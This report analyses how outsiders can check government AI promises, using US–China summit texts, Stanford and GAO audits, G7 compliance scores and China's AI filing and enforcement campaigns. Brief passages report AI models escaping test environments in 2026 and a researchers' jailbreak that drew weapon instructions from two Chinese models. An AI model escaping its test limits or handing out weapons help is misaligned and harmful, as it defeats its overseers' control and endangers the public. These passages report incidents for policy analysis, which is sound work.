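The accord is even less useful for judging whether the American government keeps its own commitments, because the government took on no duty in it. This fits the administration's stated policy. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A few days later, Trump announced a group that might do some checking (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence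 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, and its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Senior members make it easier for a group to get its way, but outsiders would also want to know whether anyone has told this one to collect the audit reports.

### Two accounts of one summit

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in the same month, each government issued its own account of what they had agreed. The White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit, and China's foreign ministry published a one-page statement. A careful reader should treat only what appears in both as agreed and attribute everything else to the government that wrote it.

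The Chinese and American accounts of the agreement overlap fairly little. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes a channel for handling AI incidents, discussion of risks and benefits, and a dialogue on AI in November. It calls the Chinese text "light on details". According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House presented the main result as a dialogue channel on risks and benefits, with a follow-up exchange in November. This difference of emphasis could matter later. A government that wanted to do the minimum could hold one general conversation and claim to have kept its promise, while the other government was still waiting for a working incident line.

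The White House also announced that both countries would refer to AI as "super intelligence", which explains why it calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Anyone can check whether Chinese ministries adopt the phrase. The name may mislead people who follow AI safety, where "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. Trump uses it for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Four days after the summit, he ordered the name change throughout the federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The talks could therefore be about chatbots or trade and still fit their name.

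Only one of the summit's AI promises, the dialogue planned for November, had a date. It was easy to check in principle, because it would either take place or not. But the September announcements show only that the two governments had scheduled it. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November does not prove that the dialogue took place, because Trump and Xi were already due to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month and could have reached the understanding there. The dialogue should count as promised rather than held until there is an exact date, a list of delegates or an account from each side. Even then, an outsider should ask what it produced, because delegates who agreed only to meet again would have kept the promise to talk without making progress on the incident channel.

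The channel has no reported deadline, and neither government appears to have defined an incident. A model that escapes from a laboratory and attacks a foreign company would presumably count. It is less clear whether a government would report an escape that its own engineers contained within an hour, or one involving a military system. Even non-binding, unverified messages can be informative, but each side can leave out whatever embarrasses it and claim it was not an incident.

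About a week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). This should lower an observer's expectations of what the talks will achieve, although it did not break the agreement, in which the two governments had promised to talk rather than to restrain themselves. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful. In Fortune, he took the emphasis on working-level contacts as a sign that the governments wanted stability to depend less on the two leaders.

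### Whose safety, and whose control

Even a promise with a date and a named official can mislead if the two sides use its main words differently. The best-known example in AI diplomacy is the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The word before it usually settles the meaning, so *shipin anquan* is food safety and *guojia anquan* is national security. But *rengong zhineng anquan* (*rengong zhineng* is artificial intelligence) could reasonably mean either, because AI can cause accidents and can also help a country's enemies.

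When a term in a Chinese statement has two meanings, the translator has to choose one, so the English version contains the translator's interpretation. The ambiguity isn't necessarily deceptive, because the official who wrote the original may care about both meanings and see no reason to separate them.

Readers can get around this problem by ignoring the label and looking at what comes with it. Officials who want to prevent loss of control would test whether models resist shutdown or hide what they are doing, while officials worried about political order would test what a chatbot says about the leadership. The agency in charge and the backgrounds of the people it sends to meetings are also clues. The same method works on American texts, in which "security" can mean protecting a model from thieves or keeping ahead of China. The summit announcements refer to "risks" without specifying which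 ones, so each government can bring its own list.

"Human control" has a similar gap. In his opening remarks at the summit, Xi called for ensuring that AI is "always under human control and serves the well-being of the people". Almost everyone can agree with this because it does not specify who has control. It could be the engineer running the model, the company that owns it, or a government that can order either of them to stop. A state that could switch off every model in the country could credibly claim that AI was under human control, but its critics might regard that power as the main danger. The phrase also leaves open whether a person must approve each action or only be able to intervene afterwards.

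To make the statement checkable, a government would have to name who can stop which systems, by what means and how quickly, and then show that those means work. If the two governments tried to write down these details together, they would soon learn how much they agreed on.

### When a vague text is a first step

Diplomats can reasonably defend vague agreements. Rivals who cannot agree on rules may still agree to meet, and they may learn there which rules are possible. An agreement can also be too specific too early. If Washington and Beijing had fixed a list of dangerous capabilities in 2023, they might now be testing for the wrong ones. Finally, a vague text lets officials who favour cooperation begin work before their opponents have anything specific to attack.

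The agreements to protect the ozone layer are probably the best precedent. In 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that did not require cuts in the chemicals destroying it. They also called for negotiations on a protocol to control those chemicals, with a conference in 1987 if possible. That year they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did require cuts. AI is harder in at least one respect, because governments may expect it to help them dominate their rivals, which none expected from making more refrigerants.

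Supporters of the Vienna text could point to a next step and a target date, which are the kind of features that Floridi's test for soft law covers. Readers can also compare successive texts. The process is making progress if the next version answers some of the seven questions that the previous one left open, but probably isn't if it only repeats the same sentences with more signatures.

The most convincing development for the Joint Commitment would be a bill that makes the audits compulsory and that Trump supports or at least does not oppose. Before that, the companies could set a deadline for the first audits and publish the standard auditors will use. Progress on the incident channel would mean a named office in each capital, a shared definition of an incident and a time limit for reporting one. After that, the best evidence would be a case in which one government warned the other about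 something embarrassing and both confirmed that the warning had arrived.

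## Scoring what governments carried out

Once outsiders have broken an official text into commitments they can check, they can record which ones the government has carried out. Researchers do this with implementation audits and compliance scores. Audits suit domestic law, which tends to name the agency that has to act. Scores, which usually average marks over many pledges, are more useful for summit declarations, which are often too vague to mark with a plain yes or no.

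### Auditing agencies against their own rules

A team at Stanford University has audited American AI policy since 2022. The first audit, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), covered three measures from Trump's first term that bind federal agencies: a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers searched the texts for instructions, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider", and found 45 requirements. For each one, they recorded who had to act, what they had to produce and by when.

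They then searched for public evidence. They counted a requirement as implemented if they found the required document or result, even if it was late. They counted it as not implemented if the evidence pointed the other way, or if a deadline had passed with nothing to show for it. Everything else went down as not known. These were the results in November 2022:

| Measure | Requirements | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented |
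|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership order (2019) | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI order (2020) | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

Lawrence and colleagues summarise this as fewer than 40% verified, which is correct but generous, since 12 of 45 is 27%. Some of the 12 were also very late. For example, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline. Results were worst for the Act, where agencies missed all four deadlines, including one for government-wide guidance on buying and using AI.

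Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of capacity. Agencies had too few experts and too little committed leadership, and vague instructions made this worse. The 2019 order required certain agencies to publish plans for regulating AI, but nobody published a list of those agencies. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee for one and got no answer, so they identified 41 agencies themselves, only five of which had published a plan. The researchers do not rule out other explanations, such as agencies ignoring orders they expected the next president to drop. Trump signed the 2020 order in December, a month after losing the election. A poor audit result is weak evidence of insincerity because it could equally reflect a lack of staff or doubts about how long the policy would last.

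### Better results under Biden

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained 150 requirements, and researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracked them all. After 90 days, the White House claimed that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due by then. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), the researchers could verify work on 19 of them. They confirmed 11 (52% of the 21) as fully implemented, and the other eight were still in progress. For the remaining two, they found no conclusive evidence beyond the White House's own fact sheet. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that by day 180 the share confirmed as fully implemented had risen to 71% (49 of 69 requirements).

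The Stanford HAI researchers wanted evidence from outside the White House fact sheet. They accepted that the National Science Foundation had launched a pilot programme to give researchers computing power, because the programme had a website and its partners had also announced it, but not that the Department of Transportation had set up a working group on AI, which only the fact sheet mentioned. The White House also listed some completed activities that the researchers could not match to any requirement in the order. A reader who counted the announcements would have overestimated how much of the order the agencies had carried out.

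In a third audit, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) checked whether 266 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer and published a plan for governing their own use of AI, as OMB had required in 2024. They found that 86% of large agencies had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. They contrast this with the 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order.

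These two percentages exaggerate the improvement. The 12% is five of about 40 agencies, many of them small regulators such as the Federal Maritime Commission, while the 86% is 30 of 35 large agencies. Across all 266 agencies, only 55 (21%) had published anything. A fairer comparison uses the 15 cabinet departments, which appear in both audits. Only three of them (Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs) had published a plan by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. In 2024 all 15 did so within weeks of the deadline. This comparison is still imperfect, because the earlier plans were about regulating other people's AI and the later ones were about the agencies' own. But that difference can't easily explain such a large improvement.

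The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also found good results under Biden. Wang and colleagues note that GAO checked 13 management and staffing requirements due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. GAO can ask agencies for internal records, so it can answer some questions that Stanford can't.

After Trump repealed the Biden order, auditors needed a new list of requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 94 that were current in July 2025 and applied across the government, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. These sources include both of the orders that Stanford had audited in 2022. GAO did not test whether agencies had met the requirements. Officials at OMB, which is responsible for much of the guidance, declined to meet GAO's auditors.

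In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies for fully meeting their AI requirements. GAO reported that by July 2025, three agencies had implemented four of them. This is a worse result than 13 out of 13, partly because GAO had aimed the recommendations at known failures. It also suggests that some of the gaps Stanford found in 2022 lasted for years.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "not done"

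The first audit is often easy to misread because nobody outside the government could establish the status of 26 of the 45 requirements, the largest group. If agencies had done none of those 26, they had implemented 27% of the total. If they had done all of them, they had implemented 84%. The same calculation for the first 90 days of the Biden order gives a range from 52% to 100%. Because the two ranges overlap, these figures alone do not prove that agencies complied more under Biden, though they do show that his officials left much better evidence.

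An agency may have good reasons to withhold evidence of what it did. Stanford HAI cites the Department of Homeland Security, which did not publish details of agencies' assessments of how AI could endanger critical infrastructure. The details could help an attacker, and even a list of agencies that had not finished could show which ones were unprepared. The Commerce Department also did not disclose what companies had told it under the order's reporting rules for powerful models. This reporting requirement probably had the most direct bearing on frontier safety, and it was one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

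Other requirements don't call for anything an outsider could see. An official who has to "consider" AI when planning a budget can do so without writing anything down, so finding no record should barely change anyone's opinion about whether the official complied.

The more likely the work was to leave evidence, the more a failed search should lower an observer's estimate that the agency did it. Suppose the observer starts at 50%. If the law requires publication, perhaps 95% of agencies that did the work would have left something to find, so a thorough search that finds nothing should lower the estimate to about 5%. If publication is optional and only 30% would have left something, the estimate should fall only to 41%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the missing plans for regulating AI. They are stronger evidence of inaction than most of the 26 unknowns because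 the agencies had to publish the plans on their websites and the researchers looked in four places for each one.

### Filed plans and working safeguards

An audit can also make a government look better than it is by counting an empty plan the same as a detailed one. Stanford found five published plans for regulating AI in 2022. The Department of Energy wrote only "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws that gave it authority over AI, 32 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions.

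The later plans also vary. Of the 42 agencies that filed one in 2024, 88% mentioned an internal body for governing AI, but only 33% specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and only 21% explained how they would put those safeguards into practice. Of the chief AI officers whom agencies had named publicly, 89% already held another senior post. About two-thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for any money specifically for AI. An agency could therefore comply by giving its head of IT a second title and no extra staff. That may be sensible for a small agency that hardly uses AI, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would stop a dangerous system.

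Audits usually give every requirement the same weight. In the 2022 results, an inventory of staff exchange programmes counts for as much as rules on how the whole government buys AI. Lawrence and colleagues published a verdict on each requirement, so readers can pick out the ones they care about, but very few are relevant to loss of control. Trump and Congress adopted all three measures before ChatGPT existed, mostly to promote AI and get the government to use it. GAO's list of 94 has the same problem. It includes duties to prioritise AI research, look for new uses of AI and buy models that meet the administration's standards of ideological neutrality. If every agency follows Trump's September 2026 order to call AI "super intelligence", an auditor will record full implementation, even though the change won't make any model safer.

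Agencies may also learn what the auditors count. Several departments published missing documents after Stanford released its first results in December 2022. The researchers welcomed this but warned that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as the goal. An outsider can guard against this by reading a few of the documents as well as counting them.

### Marks for summit pledges

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students centred on the University of Toronto, has published annual reports since 1996 on whether G7 members keep their summit pledges. Its volunteers give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the pledge. They average these marks and convert the result to a percentage:

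percentage = (average mark + 1) ÷ 2 × 100.

The conversion can mislead readers, because a government that started work on every pledge and finished none would score 50%. Politicians like to quote the percentages, as the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, did in 2015 when she told journalists that "Germany, with its 87%, comes off pretty well".

A government's score depends on what the analysts require for each pledge. At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the G7 leaders promised to try to "ensure" that AI makes employment more inclusive and gives people equal chances at work. To score this pledge, the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) distinguishes strong actions from weak ones. Strong actions include funding research on how AI will change work, creating retraining programmes and developing AI courses for marginalised communities. Weak actions include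 attending meetings, consulting trade unions and expressing support.

Each of the eight members (the seven countries and the European Union) got +1 if it took at least four strong actions, and 0 if it took one to three strong actions or several weak ones. A member got −1 if it took no strong actions and fewer than four weak ones, acted against the pledge, or promoted AI at work without doing anything for inclusiveness. France got 0 and the other seven got +1. The average was 7 ÷ 8, or +0.88 after rounding, which converts to 94%.

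A government could therefore earn 50% with a few meetings and speeches. The top mark takes more work, but it still measures activity. Rudolph and MacKellar define "ensure" as making something certain to happen, yet a member that had taken its four actions could get full marks even if job opportunities became less equal. Most rich countries would probably have funded some AI research and training in 2024 even without the Apulia summit.

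### The Kananaskis results

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored what G7 members did in the year after their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The average score was +0.61, or 80%. The European Union scored 95%, the United Kingdom 90% and the United States 73%. China has no score because it is not a G7 member. The average was 80%, but members complied fully in 66% of cases. Of the 160 marks in the published table, 106 are +1 (full compliance), 45 are 0 and nine are −1.

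Six of the 20 pledges come under the heading of the digital economy:

| Pledge | Average mark | Percentage | Members with only partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close digital divides with poorer countries | +0.88 | 94% | Germany |
| Help small businesses adopt AI | +0.75 | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Promote investment in quantum technology | +1.00 | 100% | None |
| Protect data against quantum computers | +0.75 | 88% | France, Japan |
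| Train workers for quantum jobs | +0.75 | 88% | Italy, United States |
| Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | +0.75 | 88% | Japan, United Kingdom |

Members earned 39 full marks out of a possible 48 on these pledges and never scored −1, so they averaged +0.81, which converts to 91%. The United States averaged +0.67 (4 ÷ 6), or 83%. On the other 14 pledges, members averaged only 76%.

In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), John Kirton of the G7 Research Group cites almost the same figures, 91% overall and 84% for the United States, to support the claim that the G7 is a "proven performer" in governing AI and quantum technology. But none of the 20 pledges concerned AI safety. Only two of the six digital pledges were about AI, and both were promises to use more of it, which a government could keep while racing ahead without any safeguards.

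The analysts scored only 20 of the 148 commitments made at Kananaskis, and one they left out might have dealt more directly with safety. They say that their selection reflects the summit's agenda. Until they score a promise to test models or share information about accidents, high scores on digital commitments are no reason to expect that G7 members would keep such a promise. Scores are also hard to compare across summits because the leaders made different promises each time. The average fell from 96% for the 2023 summit in Hiroshima to 92% for Apulia and 80% for Kananaskis, which could mean that the leaders tried less hard or that they had promised more.

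### The same method applied to companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also scored 16 companies on their voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. They split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

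Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several of them had no models that produced either. Companies got no marks for work they kept secret, whereas Stanford's federal audit would often have recorded "not known". This difference matters most for the protection of model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, but at least some of them may have had protections they preferred not to describe.

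The study also reflects badly on the government, because the White House publicized the commitments but set up no way to monitor them. The researchers suggest that companies should publish a report six months after signing such commitments. For the accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, that would mean a report at the end of March 2027.

### What country indices measure

Several organisations publish indices that compare countries on AI, and people sometimes cite them as evidence that a government is responsible. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) surveys their methods and finds that each has a different focus. A high ranking may reflect many researchers, fast computers or a long list of strategies, none of which shows that a government kept a promise.

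The index closest to the subject is the AI Index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. It has five components, one for each of the recommendations to governments in the OECD's AI Principles, which cover research investment, infrastructure, policy, skills and international cooperation. The OECD (2026) presents the index as a measure of both national AI capabilities and progress in carrying out the recommendations, so it mixes what a country has with what its government has done. A rich country with a large AI industry and few rules could therefore do well on several components.

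The OECD acknowledges these limits. It says the index is not a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation, and advises care in comparing years because the data change. The index covers only OECD members, so it leaves out China. When planning it, the OECD wanted a "government-endorsed methodology". Endorsement makes officials more likely to use the results, but governments seem unlikely to endorse a method that would embarrass many of them. Outsiders can best use the index to find policies worth auditing and to estimate whether a government has the capacity to keep a promise.

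### High marks for easy promises

A government can score well by promising only what it already planned to do. Political scientists argued about this problem in the 1990s, when research on compliance was reviving. Simmons (1998) recounts in *Compliance with International Agreements* that the subject had been marginal for decades because the dominant "realist" school paid little attention to international law. Some of the new researchers found that states mostly complied with their agreements even though hardly anyone enforced them. They attributed most failures to vague texts, weak administrations or events outside a government's control, and recommended help, consultation and openness rather than punishment.

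Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion. Governments choose their agreements, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She finds no more wrong notes at their concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals and decides that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

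The difficulty of an agreement can be measured by its depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. A deeper agreement offers more benefits but also makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each country would retaliate against cheating for two periods, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

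Compliance scores can favour a government that promises only what it already planned to do. Suppose Ruritania and a neighbouring country each plan to test ten models next year. Ruritania promises to test ten, does so and gets full marks. Its neighbour promises 30 and tests 25. On the G7 scale the neighbour would probably score 0, which means partial compliance and is equivalent to 50%, even though it tested 15 extra models and Ruritania tested no extra ones.

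More demanding pledges can be harder to keep, as the climate treaties show. The 1992 convention gave rich countries an aim of limiting their emissions that was so loose they could hardly violate it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave many of them numerical limits, and Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

One reply to this objection is that shallow agreements, such as the incident channel between the United States and China, can still be useful. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with such agreements, but say that keeping them is a poor guide to whether states would keep harder ones. Depth is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without its promise. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates are crude, and suggest using the situation when the states signed, or the trend before that, as a baseline.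 A baseline is harder to set for AI than for tariffs, because developers were already testing their models before the Bletchley summit and would probably have tested more as the models improved, whatever governments declared.

The Stanford audits partly support the researchers whom Downs and colleagues criticised. Vague instructions and a shortage of experts explain much of the failure in 2022. After the White House gave the cabinet departments clearer instructions and closer attention, their published plans rose from three to 15, apparently without any threat of a penalty. But appointing an officer and publishing a plan are easy. The audits cannot show whether clear instructions would be enough to make an agency block a popular product, or delay a model from a company that the president regards as vital to beating China.

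Low marks on easy promises are more informative than high ones. If agencies miss every deadline in a law that mainly requires guidance and staffing plans, outsiders have good reason to doubt that those agencies could run a demanding testing programme. High marks are impressive only when keeping the promise hurt someone the government wanted to please.

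## What enforcement records show

Enforcement usually requires a government to upset somebody. An agency can publish a plan or appoint an officer without making enemies, but a company that loses a product or pays a fine will complain, and its investors may too. An enforcement record is therefore harder to fake than most of what an audit counts, but it is also easy to misread, partly because governments choose which parts to publish.

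### How to read the numbers

An outsider should start with the regulator's legal powers, because they limit what its enforcement record can show. If a regulator can only send letters, the record will contain no fines. The next step is to find out how often the regulator uses each power, against whom, for which harm and with what penalty. The size of a fine matters relative to the size of the company, since a fine that would close a small company may be trivial for a large one. It is hardest to learn whether anyone behaved differently afterwards, and regulators tend to say little about it.

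The number of enforcement cases means little without the number of inspections. Suppose 50 of Ruritania's 100 AI companies skip a required test, and the regulator inspects ten companies at random and punishes the offenders it finds. It will probably punish about five. If only five companies skip the test and the regulator inspects all 100, it will also punish five. Five offenders in ten inspections suggest widespread cheating, while five in 100 suggest good compliance. Even this ratio can mislead if the regulator inspects only after complaints, because it will then find offenders at a higher rate than random checks would.

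Very large totals are also hard to interpret without a denominator. Qian (2026) reports in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* that one Chinese campaign in 2025 removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, or about 16,000 a day. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, so the campaign removed roughly one item for every 8,000 new videos. The comparison is rough because the removals included other kinds of content, but it suggests that the campaign removed little relative to what people uploaded.

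Enforcement totals can also mislead because a regulator can count a deleted post, a suspended account or a blocked app as one action each, although they differ enormously in importance. A refusal to let a model launch might matter more than a million deletions, but it often leaves no public trace. Regulators pick their published "typical cases" to teach companies a lesson, so the cases are not a representative sample.

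A regulator may bring many cases that don't concern the risk the government promised to address. If a government promised to prevent loss of control of AI, its cases about pornography are very little evidence of whether it will keep that promise.

The strongest test of a government's commitment to a rule is whether it enforces the rule against companies it wants to succeed, since almost any government will punish a fraudster or a foreign competitor. This test can still mislead if the government has had an unrelated dispute with the company, because it may be using the rule to retaliate.

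### China's review before launch

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech. Its strongest power over AI developers is requiring many services to complete a filing before the public can use them.

The filing grew out of a much weaker rule from March 2022, when China began to require companies to register recommendation algorithms, such as the ones that choose the next video, within ten working days of offering the service. Rules on synthetic media and then on generative AI repeated the requirement in nearly the same words. But the procedure for generative AI became far stricter in practice, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which the pseudonymous Bit Wise read Chinese legal analysis and interviewed lawyers in 2024.

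A company usually completes the ordinary algorithm registration first, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it then has to file the model as well. It submits its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own security tests. It also creates accounts that let provincial officials, or possibly outside agencies working for them, test the model. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

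Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' observations that many companies now merely register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 draft, Zhang describes the assessment as a licensing requirement on paper. Sheehan's description fits the interviews better. An official who can keep a product off the market by not accepting a form has the power of a licensing authority.

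China's published filing totals don show how strict officials are. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Local regulators had also registered 435 applications that build on models already filed. The authorities do not publish refusals, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and reapply. The increase in 2025 could mean that more companies had models to file or that the process had become easier. The head of the CAC had promised in August 2024 to streamline the filing and lower its cost.

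An estimate from the Chinese news outlet 36kr has the same problem. The outlet counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45% had been registered. The rest may not all be failures, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

The contents of the test are better known. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined a standard that took effect in November 2025. It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, including threats to national unity and social stability, though some of the 31 risks would be familiar to safety researchers elsewhere. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.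 The people Bit Wise interviewed also agreed that officials care most about content.

According to Zhang, the generative AI rules that require the filing also exempt companies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. The OpenAI models that broke out in July 2026 were still in a test environment. A Chinese developer could therefore have a similar accident before the filing rule applies, although other Chinese laws, such as those on hacking, might still cover the accident.

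### Labels and clean-up campaigns

Few governments have written AI rules as detailed as China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025. The rules require hidden data in every AI-generated file and a visible label on AI-generated content that might confuse the public. Developers must add the labels, app stores must check that apps comply, platforms must look for AI-generated content that lacks labels, and users must declare what they made with AI.

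The CAC enforces these and other internet rules partly through periodic campaigns called *Qinglang*, which means "clean and bright". Campaigns have an old place in Chinese government. Zhang explains that officials use them to break through bureaucratic routine and get many agencies and companies moving in the same direction. They also produce impressive totals:

| Campaign | Items removed | What officials were looking for |
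|---|---|---|
| 2025, over two months | 960,000 | Problematic AI content, including unlabelled material |
| Announced in February 2026 | Over 543,000 | Illegal and non-compliant content |
| April to July 2026 | Over 6 million | Unfiled models, weak safety checks and filters, data poisoning, faulty labels |
| Second phase, reported in September 2026 | Over 5.61 million | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |

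Claw Times, the source of the February figures, also reports that the CAC penalised more than 13,400 accounts. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (Wang, 2026) reports that in the next campaign officials also took down more than 14,000 AI products, suspended over 26,000 accounts and removed nine illegal open-source datasets. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that they acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps in the second phase. The second total for removed items is lower than the first, so it presumably covers only the later phase.

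The three campaigns of 2026 together removed more than 12 million items. Their announced targets did not include loss of control or help with biological or chemical weapons. The closest were weak safety checks and data poisoning, which is planting bad examples in the data a model learns from. Poisoned data could make a model dangerous, but it could also make one repeat political claims that the government dislikes. The reports don't break down the totals by harm, but the stated aims suggest that nearly all the removals concerned content, identity and paperwork.

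Individual cases look similar. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that police published 14 cases of online rumours that hurt businesses, several of which involved AI. In one, a man used AI to fake a video of a car crash. Most offenders received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) mentions that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, was prosecuted over pornography that the service generated. HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) summarises another batch of cases, which the CAC published in September 2026. Two of the most notable concerned AI labels and companies that resell access to large models, but others concerned weak passwords and a property company that secretly used facial recognition on its customers.

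China may be starting to widen its aims. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the earlier rules gave little guidance on autonomous agents, which can act on a user's behalf, and that new rules address them. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC's latest safety framework, published in September 2026, also covers agents and open-source models. A case against a developer whose agent acted without permission would be the first good sign that officials enforce these provisions. Moonshot would be an obvious candidate, since one of its models was among those that went beyond the limits of their tests in 2026, but Xinhua's summary of the September results does not mention the company.

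### Did Chinese companies change their behaviour?

Developers changed their labelling practices somewhat. Qian found that they do label their output, but that business interests affect how they do it. ByteDance's image and video generator, Jimeng AI, puts visible marks on what free users make but lets paying users avoid them. This can be legal if the company signs an agreement with the user, keeps records, and leaves the hidden data in the file. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, omits the watermark by default because Chinese rules do not apply to it, but people in China can reach it through a VPN.

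A screenshot can also remove hidden labels, leaving platforms to rely on detection software and human reviewers. Qian cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% on real photographs with AI edits. In February 2026, a researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, a social media platform. In early June, after another campaign had started, Qian still found many there and on WeChat. Platforms also wrongly flagged work by human writers and artists, some of whom livestreamed themselves working to prove they had made it.

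Qian argues that the CAC does not expect full compliance and uses the campaigns to keep violations within a tolerable range. That may be the most any government can manage with current detectors. But the CAC decides privately what is tolerable, so outsiders cannot check whether the policy has succeeded.

Companies do some of the clean-up themselves. Rednote handled over a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI. It had its own reasons to act, because automated accounts spoil a platform that people visit to meet other people. If officials had included Rednote's figures in a national total, they would have taken credit for work the company probably wanted to do anyway.

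The rules seem to have changed models most on political content. Colville asked three Chinese models in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave only a stock answer about the government's support for minority cultures, and the third recommended some programmes but added praise for the government's work. Later in 2025, China Media Project researchers used a well-known trick that OpenAI had already blocked to get instructions for making explosives, poisons and a biological weapon from both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

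These were small, informal tests, and the models are now old. Colville also compares the five minutes his team needed with the longest time British government testers needed for the models they tested, seven hours, which makes the gap look as large as possible. Still, the two results together suggest that the filing system can change how a model answers when officials test for something and care about the result. Officials had not achieved this with weapons in 2025.

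### Lenient, strict, or both

Zhang mainly argues that Chinese AI law helps the industry more than it restrains it. She compares the 2023 rules with an earlier draft, which made companies responsible for the truth of what their models wrote, whereas the final rules required only appropriate measures. The draft also gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content, a deadline the final rules dropped. Officials had reasons to be lenient. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. The economy was also weak, and American limits on chip exports had made falling behind more harmful.

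Zhang concludes that the rules offer the Chinese public little protection and send companies a credible signal that the state supports growth. She thinks this could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but that slow regulation might lead to accidents or even disasters.

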